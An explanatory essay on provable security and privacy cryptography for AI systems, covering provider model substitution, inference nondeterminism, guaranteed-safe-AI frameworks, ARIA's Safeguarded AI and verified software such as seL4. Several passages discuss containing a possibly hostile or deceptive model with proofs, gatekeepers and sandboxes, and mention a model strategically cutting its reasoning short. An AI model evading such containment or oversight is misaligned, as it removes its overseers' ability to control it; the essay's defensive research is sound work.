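# Provable security and privacy-enhancing cryptography for AI systems

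## Who must trust whom when an AI model runs on a remote machine

Most people who use a large language model send text over the internet to a company's computers, which send text back. In this setting, provable security means giving the people at either end a mathematical argument, or something close to one, that nobody read the text, that the advertised model produced the reply, and that the system stayed within its rules, none of which they can observe. Privacy-enhancing cryptography protects data during use, as well as in transit and in storage. Both fields are decades older than language models and are hard to apply to them mainly because the models are so large.

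### One request and the people behind it

Suppose a hospital's software asks a language model for a summary of a patient's letter. It sends the request through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The hospital is the user. The model owner trained the model and holds its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. The machine operator runs the computers. The owner and operator are often different companies. For example, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, along with the company's own API, as routes to its Claude models. An auditor is anyone outside the arrangement who wants to check it, such as a regulator or an academic.

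The operator has the most opportunity to do harm. It controls the memory that holds the prompt and the weights, so it can read the letter and copy the weights, which are the model owner's main asset. Whoever runs the service can also deliver something other than what the user pays for. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving individual API responses correct, lists the options: a smaller or older model, numbers at lower precision, skipped layers, a truncated prompt, a cheaper system prompt (the hidden instructions that a provider places before the user's text), less hidden reasoning, or a stored answer to a similar earlier question. All of these save money. A user could also doctor a reply and blame the provider, and an auditor with access to weights or conversations could leak them. Finally, even if everyone does what they promised, the model may still get the patient's dosage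 wrong or obey an instruction that somebody planted in the letter.

The best field evidence on how often providers cheat comes from the fringe of the market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each serve one named model) from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares the answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a failed fingerprint test supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it. We can also infer little about the large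 clouds from three popular resellers.

Honest providers also make mistakes that change what users receive, and outsiders have difficulty telling these mistakes from fraud. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. The error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and Anthropic deployed a fix a month after the error first appeared. In April 2026 the company added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make it less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the tool's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

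Users cannot always tell from the replies which model a provider ran. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of lower-precision versions of the same models. The classifiers were between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate, about the same as guessing, though the same set-up tells different models apart about 98% of the time. Statistical audits over many replies do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, and counts the outliers. In 13 of 16 test settings, it needed 200 requests to detect, with a probability of at least 0.69, a provider that diverted 10% of traffic to another model. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it almost never detected the substitution,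 even when 25% of traffic was diverted. The auditor also needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, so the method cannot be used for closed models.

### Confidentiality, integrity, safe behaviour

These dangers threaten three different properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties learn the prompt, the reply or the weights. Integrity of the computation means that the reply came from the agreed model, at the agreed precision, with the agreed system prompt. Safe behaviour means that the model stays within stated limits, whatever input it receives. An operator breaks confidentiality by reading prompts or stealing weights, and breaks integrity by swapping the model or editing the system prompt. If the agreed model runs unaltered but gives dangerous advice, only safe behaviour has failed.

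A guarantee of one property does not provide the others. Encryption that lets a server compute on a prompt without reading it does not stop the server from using the wrong model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) accordingly treats private inference and verifiable inference as separate subjects. A proof that the right model ran does not protect the user if the model itself is bad. Song says his system does not protect against a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short, or against false information from outside tools. Even a well-behaved model gives the user no privacy if the machine's operator logs everything.

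Protecting privacy can make integrity harder to check. Anthropic had trouble tracing its 2025 bugs partly because its privacy controls limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, which kept them from seeing the faulty replies.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. LLaMA 2-13B, the worked example in How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, has 40 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers and 13 billion weights.

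Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication. Given an input vector x and a matrix of weights W, each output number is a sum of products:

y_j = x_1·W_1j + x_2·W_2j + … + x_n·W_nj

with n in the thousands. Between the multiplications come non-linear functions, without which the feed-forward parts of the network would collapse into one big multiplication. There are activation functions such as GELU, which bend each number separately; normalization steps, which divide by a square root; and softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The distinction matters a good deal for cryptography. Proof systems handle sums of products directly, whereas exponentials and square roots, as Xia and colleagues explain, are expensive to express as arithmetic and need special treatment.

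Each layer also contains an attention step, through which a token takes in information from earlier ones. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It multiplies the current token's query with all the keys so far, applies softmax to the resulting scores, and uses them to average the values. At the end of the stack, every token i in the vocabulary receives a score ℓ_i, its logit, and a probability

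p_i = exp(ℓ_i/T) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/T)

where T, the temperature, sets how random the choice will be. The server draws one token, appends it to the sequence and starts again. At temperature zero it always takes the token with the highest score, a procedure that goes by the name of greedy decoding.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so servers keep them in memory in the KV cache. This splits the job into two stages. In prefill, the server runs the whole prompt through the network and fills the cache. In decoding, it produces the answer token by token, with a pass through the network for each. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while decoding speed depends mostly on how fast weights and cache arrive from memory. Operators therefore process many users' requests together in a batch, so that each weight they fetch is used for many requests. On Google's TPU v5e chip,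 arithmetic becomes the bottleneck in the weight multiplications at a batch of about 240 tokens.

Providers also save memory through quantization, which means storing or computing a model's numbers at lower precision, often as small integers. In bf16, a 16-bit floating-point format, the weights of LLaMA 2-13B take 26 GB, and the cache for a single sequence of 8,192 tokens adds 6.7 GB. Storing the weights as eight-bit integers would reduce the 26 GB to 13 GB. Quantization is normal and mostly harmless, but a dishonest provider can quantize more than it admits.

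### Why two honest machines disagree

An auditor who holds the weights cannot catch a substitution by running the same prompt at temperature zero and comparing the two texts, because two machines running the same model can also produce different texts.

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a three-digit example in which 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, so 3.4 is lost. How much is lost depends on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of terms. GPU software splits that sum in whichever way runs fastest, and different splits give slightly different totals.

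Thinking Machines found that the same prompt can get different answers because the server processes requests in batches of varying size. The software splits sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one user's answer depends on other users' traffic. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish in random order, but the company found that the same multiplication on the same GPU gives the same bits every time. In its test, 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

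Hardware also affects a model's output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven test multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the vendor's software. None of the seven produced identical bits on all three GPUs. The differences were at most a few millionths of the output scale, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference that small can change which one is chosen, and the texts then diverge. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested a small reasoning model on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bf16, the standard deviation of its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 9.15 percentage points, and its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic,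 both figures were zero.

Engineers can remove the disagreement by fixing the order of addition. Thinking Machines kept the order the same for every batch size, after which all 1,000 answers matched, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. This method works on only one kind of hardware at a time. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order across GPU types and got bit-identical results for matrix multiplications, but their method doesn't change attention or use tensor cores, the GPU's specialised matrix units.

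Ordinary services do not run this way, so anyone who checks their output has to allow some tolerance. The tolerance may be fairly tight. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found only sparse divergences across thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds, concentrated at a small number of token positions. Still, any tolerance gives a provider some room to cheat. Song measured how much computation a provider could skip on a small model by ignoring earlier tokens with very little attention weight, while staying within the range of honest rounding. The provider could skip 12–15% for contexts of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for 16,000 to 32,000. These figures are upper bounds because they assume the provider knows in advance which tokens to ignore.

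### What a guarantee consists of

A specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough that someone can prove the system meets it. It is fairly easy to specify that a reply is what the agreed model computes from a given prompt. Specifying that a summary will not harm the patient first requires a mathematical definition of harm.

The owner fixes "the agreed model" by publishing a commitment to its weights. This is a short value that doesn't reveal the weights but prevents the owner from later passing off other weights as the originals. The prover, usually the provider here, produces a proof about a computation, and the verifier checks it. The proof system is sound if the verifier accepts a false statement only with a stated, very small probability.

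The proof establishes only that the share of bad computation lies below a threshold. Song puts the probability of accepting a false statement at no more than 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. But at the default threshold of one half, a provider who skips 49% of the work on every reply will pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 takes roughly 6.6 times as much proving work.

A security guarantee also depends on the kind of adversary it assumes. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets, like an operator who runs the right model but keeps a copy of every prompt. A malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. A guarantee that covers only semi-honest operators does not apply once an operator deviates.

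The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, and it tends to be larger than people expect. Anthropic traced one fault to how the compiler for Google's TPU chips handled precision. Some operations ran in 16 bits and others in 32, which gave conflicting results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration. A commitment to the weights would not have caught this, because the fault was not in the weights.

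Every security proof shows that a property holds if certain assumptions hold. Xia and colleagues write that a valid proof establishes its claim "under the proof system's security assumptions". Some assumptions are mathematical (nobody can find two sets of weights with the same commitment), some are physical (nobody has tampered with the chip), and some are social (at least one of several companies is honest). An attacker who cannot break the proof will try to violate one of the assumptions or look for harm that the property does not cover.

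Researchers disagree about which assumptions to rely on. The most ambitious want to prove that an AI system itself meets a mathematical specification of safe behavior. Others would limit machine-checked proofs to the conventional software around the model, where it is much clearer what "correct" means. Designers of secure agents assume that the model will sometimes misbehave, and have a separate program enforce the rules on what it may read and do. Supporters of zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it, want providers to prove that a reply came from the model they committed to, or that training went as declared. Encrypted computation would keep the operator from seeing the prompt. Trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that isolate code and data from the machine's operator, offer secrecy and integrity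 at good speed to anyone willing to trust the chip's maker. The proposal that requires the least computation is to recompute a random sample of the work, which has a good but not certain chance of catching a cheat.

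## The case for proving that AI systems behave safely

Developers judge the safety of a language model mainly by testing it, which can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out. As Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results may also stop holding when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. They may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars.

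Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to follow the example of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Developers of AI systems that could do great damage would similarly have to supply a mathematical argument for safety before anyone runs the system.

### An untrusted machine can write the proof

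Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) present the boldest version of this view in *Provably Safe Systems*. They want people to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of work, only with a proof that it meets the requirements people set for it.

The argument starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find and easy to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be infeasible. Splitting the proof into parts makes the search much smaller. If a whole proof has 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion, then two half-length proofs have only 2²⁰ each, about two million in total. By contrast, the program that checks finished proofs in Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python, and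 its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

It therefore does not matter who finds the proof. An AI system that people distrust can supply a program with a proof that the program meets its specification. The checker rejects any proof that contains an error, so a program whose proof passes meets the specification even if the AI that wrote it is hostile. People have to understand the specification and the checker, but not the proof or the AI.

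George Necula proposed this arrangement, proof-carrying code, in the late 1990s for fairly simple properties, such as a program never confusing one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to whole AI systems and the machines around them. Graphics chips would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and DNA synthesis machines would operate only when given one. A terrorist group trying to release a virus would then face such a check when it designed the virus, when it ordered the DNA and when it launched drones to release it. Much of this hardware does not exist yet, and Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the open research problems.

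They also expect that most of the AI systems people eventually deploy will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. In their view, neural networks are valuable because they learn well, but ordinary software could do what a network has learned to do just as efficiently. An AI could write that software, or researchers could extract it from the network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They admit that this is controversial. The plan depends on turning a large language model into readable code, which nobody has done yet.

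Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that only proof can guarantee control. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, they reason that any system that can't be proved safe can be made unsafe, and that a powerful enough adversary may find out how.

The argument from Gödel's theorem is weaker than it looks. The theorem implies that a proof exists, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find, so an engineer who searches for one and fails has not learned that the system is dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anybody having proven it. They reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can manufacture, whereas nobody can manufacture a valid proof of a false statement. The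 real argument for proofs is therefore about trust between people and machines that may be smarter than they are, and it does not depend on Gödel's theorem.

The argument also assumes that people can write down what they want. This is much harder for "don't harm humans" than for a property like "nobody can log in to this computer without valid credentials". Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with the easy properties.

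### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed these ideas into a more general framework called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a numerical bound on the risk that it does not. Without a world model, one can only prove things about the AI's outputs, while people mostly care about their effects.

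A water tank shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an AI system controls the inflow. Once a minute it reads the water level h, in centimetres, and adds u centimetres of water, where u is between 0 and 5. Customers then draw off an amount d, which nobody can predict exactly, but which the engineers believe to lie between 1 and 3. The world model is

h_next = h + u − d, with 1 ≤ d ≤ 3

and the specification is that the level must always stay between 10 and 100. The verifier considers the worst case in each direction. The risk of overflow is greatest if customers draw only 1, and the risk of running low is greatest if they draw 3. An inflow u is therefore safe for the next minute if

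h + u − 1 ≤ 100 and h + u − 3 ≥ 10.

Checking each action this way is not enough, because the tank might reach a level at which every possible action is unsafe. The engineers also need to prove that a safe action always exists. A backup rule could add 3 when the level is below 50 and nothing otherwise. If the level is between 10 and 50, the next level is between 10 and 52. If it is between 50 and 100, the next level is between 47 and 99. Both results are within the permitted range, so by induction, a tank that starts within the range stays there forever, as long as the backup takes over whenever the AI proposes something unsafe. If the level is 97 and the AI proposes to add 5, the level could reach 101, so the verifier blocks the proposal and the backup adds nothing.

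The proof does not require looking inside the AI, so the tank would be safe even if the AI were a huge neural network with unknown goals. It also does not require predicting what customers will do, because the world model allows any behaviour within a set and the verifier covers all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour in general this way.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model, though. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 8 centimetres in a minute, the level can fall below 10 even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, then a system that is provably safe for n steps relative to the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

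(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the tank's model fails in at most one minute in a million, the bound is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. Guarantees over long periods therefore require extremely accurate models. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They also recommend monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and having a backup that depends on weaker assumptions than the main system.

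Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None, or a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in all possible worlds |
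| Specification (levels 0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety, or a complete encoding of what people want |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | None, or ad hoc tests | Automated searches for inputs that cause failures | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |

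Today's testing of language models ranks near the bottom of the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above. At level 8, an automated test can run for a finite time and report how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, and it includes ordinary formal proof. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read, which is unnecessary if they trust the checker.

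The tank is easy to model because a single line of arithmetic describes it. Some of the paper's own examples are much more complex. For an AI that diagnoses diseases, the world model covers the human body and its environment. For one that designs climate interventions, it covers the climate. For the hospital's summary of a patient's letter, somebody would have to model what the doctor does after reading it.

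An obvious objection is that nobody can build accurate models of such things. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. I think these are good answers, but they mean that the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Their third answer is that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models are possible. But this shows only that the AI has such a model, which humans may be unable to read. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of people.

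The framework also has political advantages. A regulator can read a specification and object to it, which is hard to do with a training process. Countries that do not trust each other could check the same certificate, much as parties to nuclear treaties verify each other's activities. Once good specifications and verification tools exist, checking the next system should take less work, so developers have less reason to skip it.

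### What researchers can prove about a neural network

The tank proof treats the AI as a black box. Researchers can also prove properties of a neural network itself, usually of two closely related kinds. An output bound states that for every input in some region, the output lies within a certain range. A robustness certificate states that small changes to a particular input cannot change the network's decision. For an image classifier that gives each class j a score f_j(x) and assigns image x to class c, the certificate states that

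f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other class j

for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from that of x by at most ε. There are far too many such images to test one by one, so verifiers use bound propagation. They start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two hidden neurons with the activation function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

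a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), output y = b − a.

The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so a lies between 0.3 and 0.7. In the same way, b lies between 1.3 and 1.7. The output is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. If a positive output means "stop sign", this proves that the network classifies every input in the region as a stop sign.

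The bounds are correct but loose. Both hidden neurons are always positive here, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The method lost precision because it treated a and b as unrelated, though both depend on x₁. With many layers, this looseness compounds until the bounds are useless. Better verifiers track each neuron as a linear function of the inputs, which gives the exact answer in this example.

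It gets harder when a neuron's input z can be either negative or positive, say between l < 0 and u > 0, because ReLU then has a kink inside the range. The verifier can enclose it between straight lines, using for instance

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

as the upper one. If the resulting bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and bounds each separately. With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases. Good tools avoid most of them, but this is the basic reason why exact verification of large networks is so expensive.

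Researchers compare verification tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. One of its 2022 benchmarks was to check whether small changes to pixels could alter the answer of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The language model LLaMA 2-13B has over 90 times as many. Besides the difficulty of size, it is unclear what a certificate for a chatbot would cover. A certificate for an image covers a small neighbourhood of that image, but the prompts that make a chatbot misbehave are often nothing like the ones its developers tested.

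Such results are useful for a small network that steers an aircraft or controls a pump, where engineers can write down the range of inputs and the outputs to avoid. They fall far short of proving that a frontier language model is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their programme may not be ready in time, and recommend pursuing it alongside tests and other less demanding methods, so that developers always have the best protection available. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, an international research agenda from 2025, likewise adopts defence in depth, in which several imperfect layers of protection back each other up.

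### ARIA's attempt to build it

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David "davidad" Dalrymple, who was first author on the guaranteed safe AI paper, launched it in 2024. Under the original plan, frontier AI would help build world models and controllers for things like energy networks and clinical trials, and a "gatekeeper" would let the AI act only when a proof showed that the action was safe. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

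ARIA funded mathematics first. Its programme website, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 theory projects, many of them on formal languages that can describe uncertain systems made of many parts. Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham, for example, is about certificates for systems that involve chance. Nine teams were starting work on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning the programme needed.

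ARIA never made that award. In its interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities he had wanted to fund, and that he would probably reject all the applicants. This fits Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would soon do much of the work of proving things, but it is one director's forecast and does not show that AI can prove anything about AI systems.

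The other half of the plan did worse. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan published in May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme had also relied on the hypothesis that companies would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA now regards as false. A gatekeeper does little good if anyone can use an equally powerful model without one. ARIA dropped the second round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks but let existing projects finish.

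The £18 million went to an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write and check proofs in parallel. Ammann also wants the toolkit to handle neural certificates. She doubts that anyone can find a direct proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. An AI might instead learn a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, keeps falling until the system comes to rest. Such a function may be hard to find, but a small trusted program can check that it keeps falling, just as one checks the proof in proof-carrying code.

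ARIA has fewer working guarantees to show so far. Its website features one application, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply chain and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test them. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

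Its new focus is cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to the code on millions of Android phones. Under its current call for further proposals, teams will work in eight-week sprints, and ARIA will have a separate "red team" attack each system they verify. The AI in these projects helps write the proofs, which are about software and hardware.

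## The case for proving the software around the model correct

A less ambitious approach is to verify the ordinary software that contains the model instead of the model itself. A language model can affect the outside world only through other programs. An operating system's kernel, which has full control of the hardware, determines which memory each program may access. A hypervisor divides one physical machine into several isolated virtual machines. A cryptographic library encrypts the traffic between them, and a sandbox confines the code that a model writes and runs. If all of these work correctly, a hostile or confused model can do only what people have permitted.

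*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) suggested building AI systems on "verified substrates" of this kind. It also explained that conventional software is easier to verify because its correctness is relative to a known machine, whereas an AI system acts in surroundings that its designers only partly understand. Verifying a kernel requires a mathematical model of a processor, but not of a patient, a doctor or the climate.

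### From specification to machine code

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel reduced to a few essentials such as memory protection, scheduling and passing messages between programs). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel always does what its specification prescribes. They wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer.

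The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code, about 8,700 lines. The scheduler, for example, decides which thread (a strand of a running program) gets the processor next. The abstract specification of 2009 allowed it to pick any thread that was ready to run. The executable specification searches queues of threads from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first thread that is ready. In the C code, the queues are lists of memory addresses.

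Klein and colleagues had to show that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher one rules out. They treat each description as a machine that moves from state to state. Let R(σ, s) mean that the abstract state σ and the concrete state s describe the same situation, for instance because the C lists point to the right threads. The proof then has to establish, for every operation:

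if R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

Whenever the code takes a step, the specification allows a matching step, after which the two agree again. If they agree at the start, they always agree, by the same kind of induction that showed the water tank stays within its limits. Suppose the C scheduler switches to thread t after checking that t is ready. The abstract scheduler could also have picked t, so a matching step exists. If the code could switch to a thread that was still waiting for a message, the specification would have no matching step and the proof would fail there.

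Most of the work goes into proving invariants, which are facts that must hold between operations. One is that the links in a queue lead to real thread records. Proving this requires checking the whole kernel, because a stray write outside the queue code could also corrupt the list. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the first of the two refinement steps.

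The finished proof implies that, as long as its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an infinite loop, and cannot be taken over through a buffer overflow. The proof assumes that programs running on the kernel may do anything to the memory they can access, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. This makes it attractive for containing AI, because the theorem holds no matter how clever the program is.

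Processors run machine code, however, and in 2009 the team assumed that the compiler translated the C correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a later step that uses automated solvers to prove that the compiled binary does the same as the C code. This removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. The step is worth having, since a compiler caused one of Anthropic's faults in 2025.

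### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification lets programs interfere with each other. Klein and colleagues therefore proved security theorems about the abstract specification, and the refinement proof showed that these theorems also hold for the code.

In seL4, a program needs a capability, a token that the kernel keeps and the program cannot forge, for everything it does to memory or other programs. A policy sorts programs and memory into groups and lists what each group may do to the others. Suppose a hospital puts an AI agent in one group and its patient records in another, and the policy lets the agent read the records but not write to them. The integrity theorem states that if the system conforms to the policy before a kernel call, the call makes only the changes that the policy authorises for the running program.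 The agent therefore cannot change the records, whatever code it runs.

A second theorem, authority confinement, ensures that the agent cannot acquire more rights than p gives it, so the same argument applies to every later call. The theorem requires a sensible policy, and does not apply if, for example, one group may hand its capabilities to another.

Confidentiality is harder to state. Comparing memory before and after a step shows what changed, but not what a program has learned. The standard solution, noninterference, compares two possible runs. Let s ~ t mean that two states look the same to an observer. If the same step takes s to s′ and t to t′, the kernel must guarantee that

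if s ~ t, then s′ ~ t′.

Two states of a machine might differ only in a patient's diagnosis, which another customer on the same machine cannot see. If a step leaves a 1 in that customer's memory when it starts from one state and a 0 when it starts from the other, it has leaked information about the diagnosis.

Refinement does not preserve this property automatically. If the specification lets the scheduler choose any ready thread, a programmer could make that choice depend on a secret, and the code would still refine the specification. The team spent 18.5 person-months removing such free choices from the specification and updating the earlier proofs.

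### What the proof cost and what it assumes

Klein and colleagues published unusually detailed figures for the work:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Functional correctness, including 9 for general tools | 20.5 |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Matching the binary to the C code | 2 |

The first correctness proof ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 23 for every line of C, and by 2014 the project had 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. The security theorems took little effort by comparison because the team could prove them about the short specification. Klein and colleagues estimate that a team using the same methods could build and verify a new kernel in eight person-years, at $127 per line of code. Conventional security certification at one of the higher levels gives less assurance and, by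 the industry's rule of thumb, costs about $1,000 per line.

Changes can also take a lot of work. Small optimisations were quick to re-verify, but one new feature that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year because it broke invariants that much of the kernel relied on.

In return, verification revealed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed before it began in earnest. Most were mistakes such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, though many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, while people have found some in unverified parts and versions. This is the project's account of its own product, but outsiders had a similar experience with CompCert, a verified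 C compiler. They tested it with random programs for about six years of processor time, and as of early 2011 it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find wrong output code.

The project also publishes a list of what the theorems take for granted. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users have to trust:

- about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, which handle entry to the kernel and direct access to hardware;
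- about 1,200 lines of boot code;
- the hardware, which must work as modelled and be free of tampering (attacks on this assumption come up later);
- the management of caches and address translation;
- an argument about how the kernel accesses its own memory, in which people could have overlooked a condition;
- any device that accesses memory directly, without going through the processor;
- for confidentiality only, the absence of leaks through channels that the model omits, such as timing.

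Some of these conditions are a poor fit for AI servers. Graphics chips access memory directly, so their drivers would also need verification, and those drivers are large and change often. Servers have many processor cores, but the multicore version of seL4 is unverified, and people have found bugs in it. The proof is strong evidence that a small kernel can be made correct, but an operator could not simply install seL4 on a GPU cluster and get the same guarantees.

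### Verified code in everyday use

Cryptographic code is well suited to verification because its specification is usually a published formula. Curve25519, a common method for agreeing on a secret key, calculates with remainders after division by 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These numbers are too large for a processor's registers, so programmers split them into pieces and write code to carry digits between the pieces. A missing carry may affect so few inputs that random tests never detect it.

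In *HACL\*: A Verified Modern Cryptographic Library* (2017), Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues proved that their code gives the same result as the mathematical formula for every input and stays within its own memory. They also proved that secrets never affect which instruction runs next or which memory address the code reads, which removes a common source of timing leaks. Mozilla has shipped code from the library in Firefox since 2017. The proofs concern the code, so users still have to assume that the underlying mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve.

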